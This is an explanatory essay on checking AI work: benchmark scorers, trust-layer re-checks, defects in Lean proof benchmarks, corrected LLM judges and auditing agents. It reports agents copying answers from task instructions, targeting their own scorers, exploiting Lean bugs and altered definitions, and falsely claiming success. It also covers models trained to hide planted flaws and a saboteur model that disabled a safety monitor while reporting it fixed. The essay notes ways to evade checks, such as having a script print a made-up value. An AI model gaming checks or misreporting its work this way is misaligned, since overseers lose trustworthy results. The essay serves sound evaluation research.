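The result doesn't rule out private proofs that a model produced a reply, because running a model is a fixed calculation. It matters more for a rule such as "no use for fraud", if a person has to judge confidential text to decide a case. Even then, a particular check may be possible, because the theorem is about oracles in general and its hard case uses random answers.

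Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the limit. If the oracle signs each answer, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds all the signed answers needed to support its claim. The checker doesn't see the questions or answers and doesn't need to repeat the tests. This requires only a standard assumption about hash functions and a signer everyone trusts. The signer could be the doctor, the laboratory or, for a digital source, an enclave. The signer sees every question. If it signs a false answer or loses its key, a false claim can have a valid proof.

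## Scoring AI agents with rules short enough to read

When the scorer of an AI agent benchmark accepts a false answer, it undermines every claim that rests on that answer, just as a signer does by approving one. Whatever the scorer accepts counts as a success, and most people who read a leaderboard never look at the runs behind it.

### From a run to a pass

In Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark of long professional tasks, an agent may have to price a set of financial options and save its results. The harness keeps the saved files and a *trajectory*, a step-by-step record of what the agent did. A grading script written for that task compares the files with an expert's answer and produces a score, which the benchmark classes as pass, partial or fail. Some of the script's checks are *gates*, and failing any one of them sets the whole score to zero. An agent that computes the right values but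 saves them as result.csv instead of the required results.csv may score zero.

Other benchmarks work in a similar way. SWE-bench runs tests on an agent's repair to software, and Terminal-Bench tests the final state of a computer the agent has operated by typing commands. Both score only the result, so nobody has to read or trust the agent. But this holds only if the agent can't change the tests, the reference answers or the recorded score, since an agent that can reach them may pass without doing the task. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had targeted the scoring of their own evaluation in July, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

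A scorer should also be short enough to read, like a script that compares 60 numbers with 60 others. But even a correct script that nobody has tampered with can pass a run that deserves no credit. If the script checks only the final file, it scores a number the same whether the agent computed it or copied it from the instructions.

### Four checks on a recorded pass

In October 2026 Sediqin and colleagues proposed a "trust layer" that re-examines passes after a benchmark has recorded them. It leaves the score alone and applies four checks:

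1. It runs the benchmark's own grader again on the saved files and compares the result with the recorded score.
2. It traces each value in the answer to a source. The value may appear in the output of a command that the agent ran, in something the agent read, in text that it typed, or nowhere.
3. It compares the agent's final message with the re-graded result, to find runs in which the agent claimed success but had failed.
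4. It has the agent repeat the task five times, to see whether all five runs end in the same band.

A language model, GPT-5.5, supplies some of the labels. It decides how serious each gate is, whether the agent made up a value with no clear source, and how bad a false claim was. A label that affects a verdict needs a majority of three votes. Fixed rules then turn the labels and the records into a verdict. For example, the rules treat a value as honest unless there is a majority for cheating.

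A person can read these rules, but even a correct rule gives a wrong verdict if the label is wrong. For each agent, between 78% and 100% of the tracing check's verdicts against it depended on the model labeling a value as made up. Sediqin and colleagues reviewed all 63 of the check's verdicts against two of the agents by hand and agreed with every one. They also planted correct answers in runs that the check had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 when the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when a program had written the value. An agent can therefore get past the check by making up a number and having a script print it.

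One rejected pass came from GPT-5.6 Sol, on a task about genetic variants. The agent scored full marks, and the grader gave the same result when it ran again. But the task's instructions stated the answer that the agent was supposed to compute, and no computation in the trajectory produced it. When the agent repeated the task five times, it got full marks three times and zero twice.

Five agents each attempted the same 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. The benchmark recorded 84 passes, but only 19 cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, with a partly different set of five agents, 76 of 180 passes cleared all four. A pass can fail several checks, so the rows below count some passes more than once.

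| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed the re-grading | 34 | 24 |
| Failed the tracing | 31 | 19 |
| Failed the check of the agent's claim | 7 | 12 |
| Failed the repetition | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

Re-grading and repetition, which need little or no help from a model, together reject 50 of the 65 failed passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench. The model labels the gates for re-grading, but those labels mainly sort failures into kinds. They could also have been used to excuse a run that failed only on a formality, but no run failed that way.

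Tracing rejected a smaller share on Terminal-Bench, where agents often deliver code, and code contains few answer values to copy or make up. Tracing doesn't check for code written only to satisfy the tests, so the smaller share doesn't show that agents cheated less.

### What a rejection leaves open

Some of the rejected passes may be valid. Of the 34 passes on Agents' Last Exam that re-grading did not confirm, 23 were graded as failures the second time, ten belonged to tasks whose grader can't run offline, and one could not be verified. The rules reject all 34 because they require positive evidence for a pass. If the passes from tasks whose grader can't run offline are left out, the share that clears all four checks rises from 22.6% to 25.7%.

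The graders gave identical results whenever Sediqin and colleagues re-ran them on the same files, so something other than chance must have caused the 23 contradictions. The cause could have been an error in the original score, or a difference in the saved files or the offline set-up between the original grading and the re-run. The check of the agent's claim relies on the re-graded result, so it is subject to the same uncertainty.

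The repetition check is strict. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time passes all five fresh runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the rule would usually reject its original pass, even though that pass may have been genuine. This makes sense for someone who needs the agent to succeed every time. Five runs are also a small sample. In one set of repeats, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25% of 87 tasks. In a second set, which covered 50 of the same tasks, it changed band on 46%.

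Sediqin and colleagues use the verdict "gamed" to mean that they found no traceable computation. They don't treat it as proof that the agent meant to cheat, or treat a false claim of success as proof that the agent knew it had failed.

Clearing all four checks does not prove that a pass is good either. One of the 19 surviving passes came from Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had full marks on record but scored zero on all five repeats. The rule tests only whether the repeats agree with each other, so five zeros counted as stable. Sediqin and colleagues found and reported this case themselves. Anyone who reads the rule can see the gap and close it by also comparing the repeats with the recorded score. A fault in a model's judgement would be much harder to see and fix.

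### Altered evidence files

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, compared rules with AI verifiers more directly. Their system, EvidenceNet, supervises agents that reconfigure computer networks. In the prototype each agent controls one router, so no agent can see whether the network as a whole works. The agents plan and propose changes, but they can't declare the job finished. Trusted software queries the routers itself and records where and when it got each answer. It accepts the job only if all of these conditions hold:

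- It has every observation that the task requires.
- Each observation comes from the right router and is newer than the last change to the network.
- Each observation meets its success condition, and related observations agree.
- An AI verifier finds that the evidence supports the result.

The verifier can block a job but can't approve one that has failed a rule. This limits the damage from a verifier that is easily fooled, but one that is too strict could hold up good work.

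Zhang and colleagues first tested the system with 27 evidence files in which some of the evidence came from the wrong router, had been swapped for another record, or was out of date. A method that judged only the visible content accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's rules rejected them all, with or without the AI verifier.

They then tried defects that the existing rules didn't cover. They took six sound files and made four altered copies of each, with one defect per copy:

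- a snapshot that was out of date
- output from a command that the task had not declared
- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device

Two AI verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every file three times. Both accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones. A narrow rule-based checker accepted the sound files and rejected the altered ones.

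The comparison favoured the rules because Zhang and colleagues had written them for exactly those four defects before the test began, and the verifiers never saw the rules. The checker would probably have missed a fifth kind of defect. Neither verifier model was among OpenAI's strongest by September 2026, so a better one might have noticed more. The result still supports Zhang and colleagues' modest advice to write a rule for any defect that people can define precisely, rather than rely on a model to notice it.

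### When the task itself is wrong

Even a perfect checker gives a misleading score if the task is misstated. Benchmarks for writing Lean proofs show this because their scorer is Lean's kernel, which is far more reliable than most grading scripts despite the bugs of 2026. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over five such benchmarks in 13 released versions. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, and in 398 of these they certified mechanically that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem is false.

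These totals are not error rates. One defect may appear many times because several versions contain the same problems, and many of the findings are harmless warnings. Half of the certified defects are in ProverBench and come from statements entered as axioms, so a model could prove each one by citing it.

One problem in the benchmark FormalMATH shows how a small slip can make a task impossible. It concerns two sets of numbers:

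- M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, so it begins 2, 5, 10.
- N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b, which gives 2, 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on.

Every member of M is in N, and the task is to prove that N also contains another number, 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, and Lean replaces any negative difference between natural numbers with 0. When b is 1, Lean computes 1 − 4 as 0, and the formula gives 5 instead of 2. For b from 1 to 5, the values become 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10. The number 2 is still in M but no longer in N, so the statement is false and cannot be proved without cheating.

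An early version of a problem in CombiBench had the opposite fault. It described an infinite repeating word and required that no number smaller than N be a period of the word. The Lean version did not exclude 0. Because 0 counts as a period of every word, no word could meet the condition, and any conclusion follows from an impossible condition. A model could "prove" the theorem in a line or two without doing any of the mathematics.

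One of these kinds of fault lowers scores and the other raises them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems with certified defects, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. They also tested provers on a human-corrected version of another benchmark, ProofNet, and scores fell because some of the original statements had been too easy. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can have a plausible average even though many of its individual results mean nothing.

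### Proofs that passed for the wrong reason

A scorer can also go wrong between the kernel and the reported score. Until version 4.20.0, Lean's front end had a bug involving *apply?*, a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem. If the search failed, the tactic could leave a gap in the proof, and a second error could suppress the usual warning. Lean then reported success for a theorem that its kernel had never properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, passed this way.

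Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, counted how often this happened with the model's smaller version on PutnamBench, a set of 659 competition problems. Their search method made up to 128 attempts per problem and used Lean's checks to decide which approaches to pursue. It appeared to solve 44 problems, but when they added Lean's axiom-listing command to each proof, they found that 19 relied on an unproved gap, which left 25. Without the search, the same number of attempts gave 18 apparent solutions, 10 of which had no such gap. Two other provers produced no proofs with such gaps.

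The harness had already scanned each proof for "sorry", but the tactic had inserted the gap without writing the word. Both checks are short and readable, but the scan checked the proof's text, while the command checked what the theorem depended on. Bodla and Yang don't claim that their search caused the extra false solutions, but searching for whatever Lean accepts can favour exploits, as training can.

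Listing a proof's axioms doesn't reveal a shortcut in a definition. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a group of research agents whose work Lean accepted on 34 of 71 tasks because of this kind of shortcut. The proofs were valid and used no suspicious axioms, but altered definitions had changed the theorems' meaning.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a large proof in quantum computing that AI agents wrote in Lean. The published paper shows that a certain sum equals a certain matrix expression. In an early draft, the agents defined the sum as that expression, so the two were equal by definition and there was nothing left to prove. Comparator helps here only if a person has supplied the definitions, and in a long project agents often write many of them.

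Simple measures of progress did not reveal the problem either. On 29 April, the project's code contained only one explicit gap, yet 114 of its 283 planned results were not fully formalised. Agents had turned some of the missing steps into assumptions, so individual proofs compiled even though those steps had not been proved. When the team restored the correct statements, the number of explicit gaps rose to ten before falling to zero.

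### What a rule can decide

A short rule works well when the answer is already in the record of an agent's run. It can't show whether the record contains the right information or whether the task was worth setting.

| A readable rule can decide | Someone has to judge |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a file contains the expected value | Whether the expected value is right |
| Whether a command printed the value | Whether the task required the agent to compute it |
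| Whether evidence is newer than the last change | Which observations would show that the change worked |
| Whether five runs got the same result | How reliable the agent needs to be |
| Whether a proof relies on an unproved gap | Whether the theorem says what the problem says |

Language models can help with the right-hand column, though the ones tested so far were better at flagging possible errors than at confirming them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, 92 Lean problems with known labels and asked it about six kinds of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. It was much better at spotting a missing condition than a subtle mistranslation. Someone could use it to list problems for review, but not to decide which ones to remove.

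People can also turn some judgements into rules. When reviewers on the quantum computing project kept finding the same faults, the team wrote scanners for them, including one that flags theorems that assume their own conclusion and another that flags names agents tend to give to unproved assumptions. At first the scanners only reported what they found, but later they blocked changes from entering the main code. When run over the project's history, the final version of the name scanner flagged 63 items on 6 May and none from 11 May onwards. An agent could get round that scanner by choosing a different name, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks.

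The team therefore did the final check without the scanners. The finished library has 126,367 lines of Lean, all written by agents. Lean's kernel checked the proofs. An author of the original mathematical paper compared the main theorem statements with the published ones, and the team read the definitions they depend on, down to Lean's basic concepts.

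## Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

No fixed rule can decide whether a summary is fair or a reply is helpful, so testers often use an AI judge. Nobody can prove such a judge correct, as people have done for some checkers, because a proof needs an exact specification and "helpful" doesn't have one. The nearest substitute for a specification is how people would label each answer.

Testers can measure an AI judge's error by having people label a small random sample of the answers. A simple formula then uses those labels to remove the average error from the judge's overall score. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published the general method in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*.

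### Removing the average error

Suppose a judge gives each answer a score of 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). The tester wants to know the pass rate that people would have given if they had labelled every answer. The judge's pass rate differs from this by the average of (human label − judge score), which a random sample can estimate. Adding that estimate to the judge's pass rate gives:

estimate = (average judge score over all N answers) + (average of human label − judge score over n labelled answers)

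If testers drew many random samples, the first part would average to the judge's true pass rate, and the second to the human pass rate minus the judge's. Adding the two parts cancels the judge's rate, so the estimate doesn't tend to be too high or too low, however bad the judge is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for any number of labels. People therefore have to trust the labels, the random draw and one line of arithmetic, but not the judge.

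A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give its variance, treating the labelled answers as separate from the other N:

variance = (variance of the judge's scores)/N + (variance of the difference)/n

For example, suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers and people label 200 chosen at random:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
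| --- | --- | --- |
| People pass | 136 | 4 |
| People fail | 24 | 36 |

The judge passes 12% of the answers that people fail as a share of the whole sample, and fails 2% that people pass. The average difference is 2% − 12% = −10%, so the corrected pass rate is 70%. The difference is 1 or −1 for 14% of the answers and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The variance of the estimate is then:

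0.16/10,000 + 0.13/200 = 0.000666

The square root is the *standard error*, about 2.6 percentage points. The true value lies within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time. The 200 human labels alone would also give 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The judge's uncorrected 80% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so it looks much more precise than the other two estimates, but it is about 10 points too high.

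Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so having the judge score a million answers would barely reduce it. To bring the standard error down to 1 point, people would have to label about 1,550 answers, compared with 2,100 without the judge.

The labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers being scored. If the judge makes most of its mistakes on long answers and people label only short ones because those are quicker to read, the correction will be too small. The system under test also mustn't be able to predict which answers people will label, just as a data centre's operator mustn't know in advance which outputs an inspector will re-run.

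Testers often report a judge's rate of agreement with people, but this is a poor measure of the error in its pass rate. In the example, they agree on 86% of answers. Dorner and colleagues show that the pass rate from a judge with 90% agreement can still be up to 10 points too high or too low, so without a correction the judge can reliably rank two models only if they differ by more than 20 points. The correction fixes only the average. About 14% of the judge's verdicts in the example are still wrong, and nobody knows which ones are wrong outside the labelled sample.

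### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, using the judge makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 315 labels would be alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its scores are only loosely related to the human labels. The best weight here is about 0.74, which raises the equivalent number of labels to about 345. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

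The plain formula can be less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging only the human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between two chatbot replies 68.34% of the time. If its errors were equally common in both directions, the difference between its labels and people's would have a variance of about 0.32, while the variance of a pass-or-fail human label can't exceed 0.25.

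Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for new models. Suppose a judge answers each question itself and fails any answer that differs from its own. If the model is at least as accurate as the judge, it is right at least as often as the judge when they disagree, so a "fail" is weak evidence that the model made a mistake. In the paper's experiments, the reduction exceeded half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

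Without a correction, such a judge can rank models backwards. Suppose several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some others. Each additional correct answer differs from the judge's, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### Reusing the labels for another model

Labels are expensive, so testers would like to reuse them, but a correction measured on one model can be wrong for another. Suppose the judge from the example grades a weaker model whose true pass rate is 40%. If the judge's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same, it passes about 63% of the answers. Subtracting the earlier 10-point correction gives 53%, which is far too high because the weaker model gives more bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake.

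*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a formula from a 1978 paper on medical screening. The formula uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good answers it passes (136 of 140, or 97%), and its *specificity*, the share of bad answers it fails (36 of 60, or 60%).

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

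For the weaker model, this gives 0.229/0.571, or 40%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues tested the formula on six models from Chatbot Arena. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they examined would have given a more precise result on Chatbot Arena than human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

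The formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the formula can rank models wrongly when they differ. Two judges graded exam answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the formula with reused labels put it 33 points behind using one judge and 22 points behind using the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the formula magnified this difference because its denominator approaches zero as a judge gets closer to guessing at random.

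Fresh labels for each model, combined with PPI++, identified the right winner but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of the four intervals missed the true value. An unbiased method can miss in a single case, and these four intervals are not independent because they cover the same questions and models. In mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, the same approach came within about a point of the true value.

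Safety tests have this problem too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a model's reply to an attack is harmful. Judges validated on one model did worse on others, and many came close to random guessing. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a judge can become less accurate on a new model even when the prompts are identical, because the new model may write in a different style and the judge's errors may depend on style.

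### Training a model against its judge

Training the judged model to earn higher scores from the judge changes it in a more damaging way. Suppose training leaves the true pass rate in the earlier example at 70% but teaches the model to write more convincing bad answers, so that the judge passes 70% of them instead of 40%. The judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 89%. Subtracting the earlier 10-point correction gives 79%, although the true pass rate is still 70%.

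*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a way to detect this. In its case study, one model writes answers, judges them without a reference answer and learns from its own verdicts. The researchers keep a set of correct answers that they never use in training or show to the judge, and track the gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's true accuracy.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) summarises an experiment of this kind with Alibaba's Qwen3 models on school mathematics. The judge's pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat. The answers that fooled the judge also fooled judges from other model families, so adding a second judge would not have been a reliable safeguard. Within a model family, weaker judges tended to be easier to exploit.

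Fresh human labels still work here if people label a random sample of the trained model's answers and the developers don't train on those labels. People have to label new samples as training continues, which removes much of the saving from using an AI judge.

### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the browser company Browserbase described an AI judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, call it the Universal Verifier. It reads a task, such as finding a product and buying it, along with the agent's actions and screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. The design follows four principles:

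- It grades against specific criteria that don't overlap. An early version took points off for missing ticket prices and links that the user had never asked for. The final version writes its criteria before it reads the agent's run, and avoids penalising the same mistake twice.
- It scores the process and the outcome separately. An agent that works correctly but meets a login page it can't pass gets full marks for the process and a fail for the outcome.
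- It distinguishes avoidable mistakes from obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a product that is out of stock.
- It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones closely. In one run, this exposed an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement when the page gave 2.8%.

The verifier is too large to check just by reading it. It has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, and it made 65 model calls to grade one typical run. The evidence for it comes from human labels on 246 runs. Microsoft's own annotators labelled 140 of these, and outside annotators labelled the other 106. The table compares the verifier with two earlier judges, WebJudge and WebVoyager's evaluator, on judging whether the agent achieved the user's goal. *Kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

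| | Universal Verifier | WebJudge | WebVoyager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed runs it accepted (Microsoft / outside labels) | 1% / 8% | 22% / 40% | 45% / 60% |
| Successful runs it rejected | 32% / 31% | 33% / 12% | 24% / 12% |
| Kappa with human labels | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.31 / 0.13 |

Part of the gap comes from the underlying models. When Rosset and colleagues ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses, WebVoyager's evaluator accepted 10% and 28% of the failed runs, and WebJudge accepted 7% and 26%. Their kappas were still well below the Universal Verifier's. The Universal Verifier also rejects nearly a third of the successful runs, so its raw pass rate would usually underestimate a good agent.

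Rosset and colleagues also had an AI agent try to write the verifier's prompts. A human expert had reached a kappa of about 0.7 after 32 experiments over three weeks. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, started with the code but no prompts and levelled off at about 0.55 after roughly a day. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, though the ratio of the two kappas is nearer 80%. The agent mostly made small changes to fix individual errors, while the expert found general rules, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones.

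When the agent started from the expert's best version, it produced a better one. Some of the improvement may be luck, because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 even when the prompts stayed the same. Both the expert and the agent also tuned their prompts on Microsoft's 140 runs, so the scores on those runs probably overstate how good the verifier is.

### When the human labels are wrong

When annotators labeled before seeing the Universal Verifier's output, it agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, based on its kappa of 0.58 on the outside labels, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between two annotators. But the annotators gave the labels behind the 0.58 after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning.

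The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome labels after reading the verifier's verdict. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure. Many were probably corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set the right filters, but had overlooked a cheaper car in the results. But people may also defer to a detailed and confident explanation. A new group of annotators could help separate the two effects by checking the disputed runs without seeing the verdict.

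A corrected score depends heavily on which labels are used. The Universal Verifier passed 15.8% of 298 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, on the benchmark Online-Mind2Web. The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend raises this to about 19% with the error rates from the later labels, and to about 33% with those from the earlier labels. Both figures are rough because they rest on only 106 labelled runs. More labels of the same two kinds would not settle which figure is right, because the correction brings the judge's score into line with the labels, including any mistakes in them.

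### Using several judges

A panel of AI judges can reduce errors without more human work, but only if its members make different mistakes, as with Lean's kernels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or share an architecture, and also when they are more accurate. A judge from the same family as the model it grades may therefore overlook mistakes it would make itself. In the extreme case, the judge passes everything, and the corrected estimate is just the average of the human labels, which is still unbiased but no better than using those labels alone.

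Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little.

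Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, a tester who ignored the shared errors would have declared one system significantly better when the evidence didn't support it. Their remedy also starts with a small set of trusted labels, which testers use to estimate the shared errors and choose a voting method. Testers can also treat the panel's majority vote as a single judge and correct it with prediction-powered inference, which keeps the shared errors from biasing the average.

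Using a different type of model doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Some of this gap may come from disagreement among the human labellers or from unwritten marking conventions.

Testers have also tried to remove bias without new labels. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested debiasing strategies on five models and found significant improvements for only three. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that if a judge gives longer answers higher scores, testers can't tell from its scores alone whether it is biased towards length or the longer answers really are better. The paper found a strong length bias in cheap judges and none in the leading ones, so testers need a few trusted labels to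 check each judge.

### Declining to give a score

When an AI judge is unreliable, testers can send doubtful cases to a person. Kohli describes a method with a mathematical guarantee, called Trust-or-Escalate, that does this when a single judge's confidence is low. Disagreement within a panel of judges is a less reliable sign that a case needs human review. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those, and testers who sent only disagreements to a person would have missed these errors.

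Testers can also choose not to publish an overall score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends checking the correction on fresh labels for each new model, then recalibrating or withholding the score if an average error remains. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and making weaker claims when these are poor or differ between models. This check gave a clear warning in biology but none in mathematics, where the reused labels still put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

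Fresh labels and abstention don't help much with rare behaviour, which safety tests are often meant to find. A small random sample usually misses rare cases. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 200 labelled answers will contain no dangerous ones about 82% of the time. The labels would then show no missed dangerous answers, even if the judge misses all of them.

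## Testing automated auditors on models with planted faults

Researchers use AI agents to look for rare behaviour that random samples miss. An *auditing agent* talks to another model, invents situations that might lead that model to misbehave, and reports what it finds. *Gram* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind auditing system that tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. A low figure could mean that the models rarely misbehave, or that the auditor is bad at provoking or noticing misbehaviour.

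Researchers can separate these explanations by planting a fault. They train a model to have a particular fault, such as flattering every user, then give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is and count how often they identify it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check an auditor's report without understanding how the auditor works. A good test also includes models without a planted fault, because an auditor that reported every possible fault in every model would find all the planted ones.

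### A hidden goal and three agents

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal a goal involving reward hacking (earning high scores in ways its developers didn't intend). Three of four human teams discovered the goal. Expert auditors are scarce, and each team can audit the model only once because afterwards it knows the answer.

An AI agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, tested three agents this way:

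- An investigator played the hidden-goal game and won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fix on an early theory. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.
- A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named. In 88% of runs, its test correctly distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it.
- A third held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

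The investigator's score may be flattering, because Bricken and colleagues used the same game to develop the agent and to test it.

*Petri* (2025) describes a general-purpose auditing tool, built on Inspect, that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short *seed instruction*, for example to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether the model being tested switches off a monitoring system. An auditor agent then plays the people in the scenario and simulates the computer tools, and a judge model scores the conversation on 36 scales. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family, and advises users to compare the judge's scores with transcripts they have read themselves.

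### Fourteen flaws in 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One of their 14 flaws makes a model subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another makes it fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expect.

The researchers planted each of 14 flaws in two ways, training some models on conversations that display the flaw and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The resulting models often admitted the flaw when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some models to imitate evasive answers and, for others, also penalised confessions. Combining each flaw with both ways of planting it and both ways of concealing it produced 56 models.

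The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the planted flaw. A language model then decided whether any guess was correct. That is much easier to judge than whether a model is safe, but the decision still doesn't follow a fixed rule. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a developer can't act on ten different diagnoses at once.

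| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Flaw found |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| A tool that shifts the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied openings that the model must continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

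Extra tools sometimes made the auditor worse. The honesty tool led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. With the Petri summaries, the auditor found the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found the models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. It relied on the summaries and asked about a third as many questions of its own. This is not a full test of Petri, because the standard seed instructions focus on high-stakes sabotage and nobody had written any for these 14 flaws.

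The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed a flaw. Averaged over all the tools, it found 51.3% of the flaws in models that had learned them from documents and been trained to hide them by imitating evasive answers, but only 22.2% in models that had learned them from conversations and been penalized for confessing. In the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, so they recommend testing auditors on several kinds.

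### Three saboteurs and two hours of reading

The most realistic test used Anthropic's own release procedure. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and kept two benign models for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to hide from an audit. When the auditor asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the detection functions return nothing and reported that the monitor was fixed.

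Anthropic's in-house version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, then had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He was over 97% confident about the saboteurs, and gave each benign model a less than 50% chance of being one. The agent's own summary and average scores pointed to only the most blatant saboteur.

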